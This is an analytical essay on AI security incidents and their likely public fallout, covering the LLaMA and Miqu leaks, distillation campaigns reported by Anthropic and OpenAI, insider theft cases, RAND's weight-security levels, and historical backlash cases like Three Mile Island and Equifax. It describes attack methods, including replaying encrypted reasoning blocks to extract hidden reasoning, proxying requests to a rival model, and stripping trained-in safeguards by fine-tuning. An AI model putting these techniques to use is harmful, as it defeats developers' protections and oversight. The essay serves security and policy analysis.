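In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June because they were worried about spam, fraud and malware. Meanwhile, programmers were adapting the model to run on laptops. In July, only a few months after the leak, Meta itself released LLaMA's successor to the public.

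In January 2024 a Hugging Face user uploaded a strong model of unknown origin called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider giving credit, but didn't demand the model's removal.

In both leaks, people with permission to hold the weights passed them on, and no hacking was required. Neither leak led to a well-documented disaster, but both models were far weaker than today's, so this isn't much reassurance about the next leak.

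As of December 2026, no developer or government seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. A Reuters investigation of security at OpenAI, carried by The Indian Express, describes several intrusions at AI companies but no loss of weights. However, a state that had stolen weights would keep quiet about it, and the developer might not know.

### Distillation: the accusations and the replies

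Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, recalls an accusation made in January 2025 by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Three American developers came forward in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' answers. In a threat report that Toner (2026) cited in Senate testimony, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models' reasoning.

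The most detailed accusation was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges (a query and its answer), and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 1%. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to Avcioglu's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger figures in September. OpenAI published its own accusation at the end of that month, and Tom's Hardware summarizes its figures in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

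| Accuser | Accused | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
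| Anthropic | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not given |
| OpenAI | several operators, some linked to Moonshot | July 2026 | 16,000 on the two busiest days | over 4,000 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so they can't be added. At the peak, Alibaba's accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each account averaged about one every 100 seconds, day and night, which few ordinary customers do.

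The counts measure traffic, not how much ability the copies gained, and some of that traffic wasn't meant for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges as training material. Its customers thought they were using a Moonshot model, and some had typed in passwords and company documents. If this is accurate, it is also a serious privacy problem for those customers.

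OpenAI's count is much smaller because it covers a specific trick. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers hide these steps because they are valuable for training a rival model. OpenAI sends them to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The operators took a block from one conversation, put it into another, and asked the model there to write out its contents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke the encryption or got into a database. Some of the 16,000 requests may have failed, and OpenAI gave no success rate.

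Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it hasn't published the logs. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it cites distillation as another reason for them.

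The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed published its account. In July Moonshot denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. A White House official had already accused it of large-scale distillation, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

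China's government has responded more forcefully. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued an advisory about what they called "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

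Distillation seems to transfer some abilities better than others. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its knowledge. Reasoning steps seem to carry over better. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 samples from its own R1 model, mostly worked reasoning, and they improved greatly at mathematics and coding. This distillation was authorized, but its success helps explain why rivals go to such trouble to get hidden reasoning steps. The campaigns Anthropic reported in the table each involved many times more than 800,000 exchanges, though a copier would discard a lot of them.

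Developers can make distillation harder. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. The same article repeats an unverified claim from unnamed sources that the two Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would be the obvious thing to do. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which creates no suspicious accounts for the developer to detect. Toner points out that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against giving customers easy access. Since a model is useful only if it answers questions, developers probably can't stop distillation altogether.

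### Stolen know-how

The clearest case of stolen know-how is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files to a private account while working for two Chinese start-ups, one of them his own. He allegedly copied the material into a notes program and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection, and had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building to make it seem he was at work. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

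Ding's files described how to build and run the machines that train models. They wouldn't have given his start-up a working chatbot, but they might have saved it years of trial and error. Such know-how is useful for future models as well as current ones, and it is hard to contain because employees who change jobs can legally take much of it with them in their heads.

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company, which would mean that every employee could read those details. The New York Times made the intrusion public more than a year later. In the meantime, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at the company, had given board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to The Indian Express.

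In the latest case, which is still before the courts, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer had put it there about two days earlier (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there.

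Agents arrested him on 9 October. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for a flight a few days later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). A court filing says he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge is illegal interception of conversations, not theft of a model, and the recorder may not have captured much because staff found it after two days.

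Two intrusions by security researchers in 2026 suggest that outsiders could reach AI companies' internal information without a hidden recorder. In July three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the store that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI says that its main code store doesn't contain the model weights or all of its code. In October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic user records.

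These cases also show that AI can make stolen documents more valuable. OpenAI's main code store may have deterred thieves in the past because it was so large and confusing, but an AI agent can search it without tiring.

### RAND's five levels and the assessment of December 2026

In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attackers and defences into five levels each. A developer meets a given security level if it can probably withstand attackers of the same level.

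| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of that attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | one person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | criminal gangs and insiders | ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | ordinary operations by the leading state hacking services | a hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
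| 5 | the most capable states' highest-priority operations | a thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The jump from level 3 to level 4 is larger than you would expect from the budgets alone, because a state can also tap communication lines, recruit employees and protect its hackers from prosecution.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, whose account appeared in Daily Sabah, couldn't verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said they had not fully reached level 3 and were far from being able to stop China. Rosen now works at a think tank and argues that the government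 should be more involved, so she isn't a neutral party, but she spoke on the record.

Some retellings made the claim stronger. The summary line of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below a "required" level 3, although the sources had said "at or just below".

The assessment is believable partly because Anthropic had set itself a similar goal. When it introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop criminals and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a rating on RAND's scale. Asked about its employees' older complaints, it told Reuters that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. One person told Reuters that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

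A rating of 3 means that a state could probably steal the weights with a normal professional effort, not that one has done so. Weights are also harder to smuggle out than documents because the files are much larger. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a terabyte. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, it takes about three months, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic has described limits of this kind, but they would not stop a thief inside the building from carrying the weights out on hard drives.

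Reaching higher security levels means disconnecting systems from the internet, controlling suppliers around the world, and giving fewer employees access to the models. These measures slow research. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the companies will stay near level 3 unless governments fund or require stronger security.

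### What a thief could do with a stolen model

People usually argue that model theft could harm the public because a stolen model can be run without its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, are trained into the model's weights. A thief could remove many of these with a little further training, as people regularly do with open-weight models. Others, such as output filters and staff who ban suspicious accounts, are outside the model and would not come with the stolen copy. Distilled models may lack both kinds. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber attacks even if the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. This finding is important to the argument, but the evidence would be stronger if outsiders had reproduced it.

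The hardware needed to run a stolen model would rule out most amateurs but not a criminal gang. The terabyte model in the example above would just fit into a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors, which costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy but can be rented by the hour. Developers of leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, and some of them may need several such servers. Offering the model to millions of people would take whole data centres, but someone planning an attack doesn't need to do that.

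A stolen model also loses its advantage quickly, because free alternatives catch up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. More recent signs also suggest a lag of months rather than years. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as almost as capable as the leading American models. The gap differs between tasks, and if distillation helps keep it small, better defences against distillation could widen it again.

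If the lag is three months and a gang steals a model on its release day, the gang gets three months with abilities that would soon have been free anyway. Those months could matter, particularly for cyber attacks, because software companies need the time to repair flaws before everyone can find them. The head start is longer if the thief takes a model before its release, or one that the developer never intends to release widely. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer its Mythos 5 model to the general public. A stolen copy of such a model would be worth much more to an attacker than a copy of one available for a monthly fee.

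Many criminals use AI models without stealing the weights. In its September report, Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude while breaking into government systems, including one from which it took more than 300,000 national identity records. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters gang used Claude in attacks on an airline and several software companies. These people had accounts or stolen access keys. If they had the weights, Anthropic could no longer ban them or see what they were doing. Anthropic found no such cyber activity on its strongest models, so stealing those would add most to what attackers can already do.

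States, by contrast, can afford the hardware and may want the model as much for years of research as for one attack. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, treats distillation as a threat to national security because it helps Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips. This could shift military power, but the public wouldn't connect that kind of harm with a particular break-in.

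The most serious example from late 2026 involves know-how rather than weights. On 2 December the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other agencies said the risk was not immediate and widespread. An adversary that stole these findings could in theory read a large amount of sensitive Western data. Intelligence services can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, as HuffPost Greece's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* explains, so new encryption wouldn't protect messages already recorded. Such a theft could affect essential services and much of the population, which would meet the definition of a societal-scale risk. How likely it is depends on details the agencies haven't published, including whether other researchers will soon make the same discoveries.

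### Would the public care?

A model theft can cause a backlash only if people hear about it, and the public wouldn't notice most thefts because they wouldn't disrupt chatbots or empty bank accounts. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for over a year. A law can require developers to report stolen weights, but they can't report a theft they don't know about.

Even harm done with a stolen model might not be traced to the theft. If a gang used one to shut down a group of hospitals, investigators would find the malicious software and perhaps the gang, but they might be unable to tell whether the stolen model or an open-weight model had written the code. Mistral could identify its leaked model partly because the company had watermarked it and the leaker had uploaded the whole model to a public website.

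When people do hear about a theft, they may not side with the victim. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's February accusation alongside the $1.5 billion the company had agreed to pay to settle a copyright case over books. Someone who thinks AI companies copied the world's writing without asking is unlikely to be upset that another company copied their work. This might add to general dislike of the industry, but it gives people no new reason to fear AI.

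Political anger has so far gone mostly towards foreign rivals. After the arrest at OpenAI, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the case showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" was a matter of national security. The NSA's advisory on distillation aimed to protect American developers, and Anthropic asked for penalties against companies that copy its models. These are demands for more secrecy and stronger export controls. They could restrict the industry in some ways, but they treat AI as something valuable that the country should keep.

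That could change if a theft led to visible harm and the developer had ignored warnings. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about its security since before ChatGPT, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI disputes that it neglected the problem. After a disaster, journalists and lawyers would look for such complaints, and the public might blame the company that lost the model as much as the people who used it.

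## History: when accidents and breaches turned the public against a technology

People have often reacted to accidents far more strongly or weakly than the number of victims would suggest. Psychologists and political scientists have several theories about why. Although these theories weren't about AI, each implies something about which AI breaches would cause a backlash, and the aftermath of earlier accidents and data breaches offers a way to test them.

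### Dread, unfamiliarity and signals

In the late 1970s a team of psychologists asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors put it 20th, behind swimming and bicycles. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists, wrote in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, while other people also cared about the kind of risk.

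Dread and unfamiliarity mattered most. People dread a hazard if it seems uncontrollable, could kill many at once, or endangers people who don't benefit from it. A hazard is unfamiliar if it is new, invisible, poorly understood by scientists, or slow to show its effects. Dread was more closely linked to demands for strict regulation than unfamiliarity was.

Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may come. They learn nothing new about trains from a crash that kills fifty passengers. But a small reactor accident can alarm them much more if they conclude that the people in charge don't understand the technology and that worse accidents will follow.

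Most known AI security breaches are unfamiliar but cause little dread, since nobody fears for their life when a coding assistant installs an unwanted program. Slovic's findings suggest that such breaches will worry people but lead few to demand strict limits. A breach that injured people, or that nobody could stop for several days, would lead more people to demand them. The cause of a breach could also affect how people react. They are used to stolen passwords, but an assistant that obeys a stranger's hidden text might convince them that nobody really controls the technology.

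Even a terrible accident doesn't raise every kind of fear. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys from just before and just after the disaster. Afterwards, people dreaded nuclear power more and felt they knew more about it, but they rated its severity lower, perhaps because they had previously imagined that an exploding reactor would kill even more people.

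### How a reaction grows

Slovic also helped develop the broader theory set out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988). It describes two stages at which a reaction to a risk can grow or shrink. In the first, scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends spread information. A risk seems larger if it gets a lot of coverage, experts disagree in public, reports are dramatic, or the subject brings powerful images to mind, such as a mushroom cloud. In the second stage, people and institutions decide what the information means and what to do about it. Political groups may take up the issue, and people may avoid a place or product because of the stigma it has acquired.

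The effects can spread to companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French producers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. The reaction can also increase the original danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although starting and stopping are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

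An AI breach would have several of these amplifiers. Experts already disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, and most people have seen a film about a computer that turns on its makers. The theory also suggests that a breach at one developer would hurt the others, because few customers know how their products differ. However, the same process can make the public react too little to a risk. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that caused little public concern at the time. AI tools that people use every day without visible trouble could also cause too little concern.

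The social amplification of risk framework is hard to refute because it can explain either public reaction. If the public panics, we can say that society amplified the risk, and if the public shows little concern, we can say that society weakened it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't have a full theory and left open whether one could ever predict specific reactions. Kasperson (2012) still called it a conceptual framework 24 years later, in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*. It is more useful for identifying what to look for than for predicting how the public will react.

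The paper also rejects a simple contrast between true risk and the public's distorted view of it. This seems right. If a minor breach reveals that a company stores millions of medical records without a password, a strong reaction is reasonable even if the breach hurt no one.

### How an accident gets onto the political agenda

Political scientists call an event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Under Thomas Birkland's stricter definition, the event must be sudden and rare, it must do harm or reveal the possibility of harm, the harm must be concentrated in a place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at about the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition to study COVID-19. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention they will get.

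*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these focusing events changed which issues dominated the debate in their field. They could also prompt interest groups to organize, some to widen the debate and others to contain it. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on this work list media coverage, damage, the scope of the disaster, the number of voices and their attitude to existing policy as reasons why some disasters get more attention. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, apparently because earthquakes involve more politics.

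Attention doesn't guarantee a new law. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which get heavy news coverage but rarely change policy because the two sides are so far apart. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that a single event usually isn't enough, and that the opportunity for change comes when people experience the same problem repeatedly.

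The quiet theft of a model's weights would fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, since the public might learn of it years later or never. A prompt injection that emptied thousands of bank accounts in one afternoon would fit it very well, and the aftermath would depend on which groups were already organized and what they had been asking for.

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) was more pessimistic about public attention, which he described as a cycle of five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people eager to solve it. They later realize what a solution would cost, lose interest, and move on to something else. Downs thought conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than when its concern peaks, so the amount of attention is a poor measure of the danger.

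*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea against the record of American government and found that organizational activity peaked with public concern or just after it. If AI breaches follow the same pattern, governments will act soon after an alarming breach or probably not at all. The third stage could come early, because the people who want safer assistants also use them and would notice if the assistants lost access to their email. But Downs observed that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive the loss of interest. Birkland goes further and thinks events can permanently change institutions and attitudes.

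### Three Mile Island and the reactors nobody ordered

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A misleading light on the control panel made the operators think the valve had closed. They turned off the emergency pumps, and about half of the fuel melted. The plant released little radioactive material. Officials found no detectable effect on health, though later studies disagree on whether cancer was more common nearby.

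The company and state officials contradicted each other about whether any radioactivity had escaped, and there were reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor. After the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. In May, tens of thousands of people marched in Washington against nuclear power. Regulators tightened their rules. The cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

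The decline in nuclear plant building in the United States started years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending it. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, construction was far over budget, and local opposition was delaying licences.

Two cancelled projects show how hard it is to separate these causes. Both plants would have had reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the one at Three Mile Island. Carolina Power & Light planned three reactors at South River but cancelled them in 1978, before the accident. A group of Ohio utilities planned two at Erie and cancelled them in 1980, partly because new federal requirements had made plants more expensive and partly because they expected to sell less electricity. The accident was at most part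 of the reason for the Erie cancellation.

Meanwhile, the use of nuclear power kept growing. The number of working American reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had already begun. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019. The decline in orders had begun before the accident, though the accident probably deepened it and made a recovery much harder.

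The timing of the Three Mile Island accident also mattered. In 1966, part of the fuel melted at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, but nobody was harmed and few people outside the industry took much notice. Fermi 1 had few opponents, though they included a car workers' union that had fought its construction permit as far as the Supreme Court. By 1979, a national movement against nuclear power had speakers, lawyers and local branches ready when the news broke. The comparison is imperfect because the damage at Fermi 1 was smaller.

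An AI breach would therefore be more dangerous for the industry during a downturn. A company with rapidly growing sales can usually pay for stricter security. Investors are more likely to pull out after an accident if they already have doubts.

### Why the Cruise accident stopped only one company

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

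California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise employees had tried to play the whole video, that a bad internet connection had probably interfered, and that the employees had failed to mention the dragging. Cruise stopped operating all its driverless cars, its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its employees. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

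The stigma from Cruise's accident didn't spread across the industry as it had with the Swiss cheese. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permit and its cars stayed on the same streets. A year after the accident it was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Waymo did face some hostility, and in February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to one of its cars.

The most likely explanation is that people could blame Cruise without blaming driverless cars. The regulator's complaint was largely about Cruise's honesty, and Waymo was a visible example of the same technology working better. The regulator could also suspend a single permit without a new law. These factors occurred together, so it is hard to say how important each one was.

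Organized opposition didn't produce a general ban either. The Teamsters union supported a California bill to require a human in heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed it shortly before the accident and passed a similar one the following year, but the governor vetoed both. After the accident, the state adopted a much milder law that lets police report driverless cars for traffic violations.

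A developer that hid what happened in an AI breach might suffer far more than its competitors, but only if the public could tell them apart. If several companies' assistants had the same weakness, as tests of prompt injection suggest they often do, the competitors would find it much harder to present the breach as one company's failure.

### Equifax and Cambridge Analytica: anger without an exit

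In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a company that keeps records of people's debts for lenders. They used a software flaw that Equifax could have fixed in March. Equifax announced the breach that September. Within eight days its share price had fallen by about a third, and its chief executive soon left. The price took around two years to recover. In 2019 the company agreed to a settlement of at least $575 million.

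Equifax's revenue nevertheless rose in 2017 and 2018. Its customers are lenders, and ordinary people can't take their records to a competitor. Zou and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 people for *"I've Got Nothing to Lose"* and found that most knew about the breach but few had acted to protect themselves. Some thought they were unlikely targets, some didn't want the cost or trouble, and others were waiting for signs of harm.

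The main change in federal law was narrow. From September 2018, everyone could freeze their credit record for free, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow money in their name. Several states already had such a rule, so Congress had a model. It did not pass a general data security law.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018 involved misused data rather than a hack. A researcher had built a personality quiz on Facebook, whose rules at the time let the quiz collect data about users' friends. He passed data about up to 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, against Facebook's terms. Many people found this more disturbing than the Equifax theft, because the consultancy had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and claimed it could use psychology to influence voters. It is doubtful that the consultancy changed many votes.

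Facebook's shares lost nearly a fifth of their value in ten days but recovered within two months. They fell again in July, after the company warned of slower growth. In a Pew survey that spring, 26% of American users said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, and 54% said they had changed their privacy settings. But the share of adults who used Facebook was the same as in 2016, and the number of daily users worldwide rose from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later.

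The Cambridge Analytica scandal had larger legal effects than the Equifax breach. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, and California adopted a broad privacy law in June 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had been preparing a ballot measure on privacy since before the scandal, and he agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law in time. The law mentions Cambridge Analytica by name, which is unusually direct evidence that the scandal helped it pass. Without the scandal, though, Californians would still have voted on privacy that November. The scandal played no part in Europe's privacy regulation, which took effect in May 2018, because the EU had adopted it two years earlier.

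The Equifax and Facebook cases suggest that public anger is a poor guide to whether people will stop using a service. People couldn't leave Equifax, and leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends who stayed. An employee whose company has built an AI assistant into its email may have as little choice as borrowers had with Equifax, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can easily switch to another. Switching would hurt the first provider, but it wouldn't mean that the user had turned against AI.

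### Colonial Pipeline and a quieter ransom attack

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast. In May 2021 criminals got into its office network through an old account protected only by a password, and locked its files. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran dry. Here too the public's reaction added to the harm, since much of the shortage came from panic buying rather than the missing fuel.

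Within three weeks of the shutdown, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and to name a person responsible for cybersecurity. The agency had long had the power to issue such orders but had relied on voluntary guidelines. In July it required specific protective measures, which it made more flexible a year later after the industry complained. President Biden signed an order on the security of government software while the pipeline was still closed, but his staff had been drafting it since an earlier espionage case.

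In March 2022 Congress passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules. Downs would expect roughly this pattern, a quick response followed by slow work on the expensive details once the public had lost interest.

Three weeks after the pipeline attack, another gang locked the systems of JBS, which processes about a fifth of American beef. The company paid $11 million, more than twice what Colonial had paid. Its American plants were mostly running again within a few days, and shoppers hardly noticed. No comparable binding security rules followed for meat producers. This could be because the interruption was shorter, because no agency had the power over food companies that the TSA has over pipelines, or both.

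The pipeline attack clearly led to restrictive rules, but the public response was hardly a backlash against a technology. Nobody campaigned against pipelines or computers, and people mostly wanted their fuel back. A breach that disabled a widely used AI system might similarly lead the public to demand that the system work again and the government to demand better security.

### Share prices, customers and "breach fatigue"

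Famous breaches may not be typical, so studies of many breaches are a useful check. Economists compare a company's share price after a breach with the price they would have expected based on the rest of the market. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found an average loss of about 0.6%. An earlier study by Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found an average loss of 2.1% within two days. For a company worth $10 billion, these losses come to $60 million and $210 million, but share prices often move by 1% or 2% on a day without any news.

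Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, not how angry people are. If customers are furious but have no alternative, the price may hardly move. The studies also cover only companies with publicly traded shares, so they couldn't have included OpenAI or Anthropic.

Surveys suggest that most customers stay with a company after a breach. In a 2016 RAND study by Ablon and colleagues, 11% of people who had been notified of a breach stopped dealing with the company, and most of the others were satisfied with its response. Purchase records show a stronger effect in some cases. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) found that customers affected by a breach at one retailer spent about a third less, though some switched to other ways of buying from it.

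One explanation for the mild reactions is "breach fatigue", the idea that people have heard about so many breaches that they no longer care. Some evidence supports this. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) found that share prices fell less after breaches in the years following the September 2001 attacks than in the years before. NIST researchers interviewed 40 people for a study published in 2016 and found that many were tired of security warnings and felt that nothing they did would help.

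Other findings fit the fatigue explanation less well. Mayer and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people which known breaches had exposed their data. The participants had been unaware of 74% of these breaches, so they could not have been tired of hearing about them. Kwon and Johnson (2015) found that a breach at an American hospital had no clear effect on patient numbers within a year, but that breaches over three years together reduced them, which is the opposite of what fatigue would produce. The Equifax interviewees also had more ordinary reasons for doing nothing, such as cost and inconvenience.

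Public fatigue with breaches seems to conflict with the finding that policy changes after repeated events, but both could be true of different people. A customer may throw away his sixth letter about stolen data, while an official or campaigner may use all six breaches to argue for a law. A long series of small AI breaches might therefore make regulation more likely even if most users become indifferent.

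### What the lasting changes had in common

| Event | Visible harm | Main target of blame | Organized opposition | Proposal or power at hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1, 1966 | none | nobody in particular | small | no | little change |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | mass departure, few or no injuries | company and regulator | large | stricter rules, state bans on new plants | lasting distrust and stricter rules |
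| Equifax, 2017 | little that people could see | company | weak | free credit freezes | narrow law |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | disputed | Facebook and the consultancy | privacy campaign | California ballot measure | broad state law |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | fuel shortage | criminals and company | none | the TSA's existing powers | binding security rules |
| JBS, 2021 | brief stoppage | criminals | none | no | no similar rules |
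| Cruise, 2023 | one serious injury | company | unions and city officials | permit suspension | one company stopped |

In these cases, legal change was more consistently associated with a ready proposal or an existing legal power than with visible harm. Having someone to blame seems to determine where the damage falls, as the Cruise case shows, but doesn't by itself produce a law. Only Three Mile Island led to a lasting turn against a technology, and it was also the only case with a large national opposition movement and an industry already in decline.

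Hindsight may partly explain this pattern. Once a law has passed, we can nearly always find an earlier draft and call it the ready proposal, but we easily forget the drafts that never became law. The Teamsters, for example, lost even though they had a bill, an organized membership and a frightening accident on the news.

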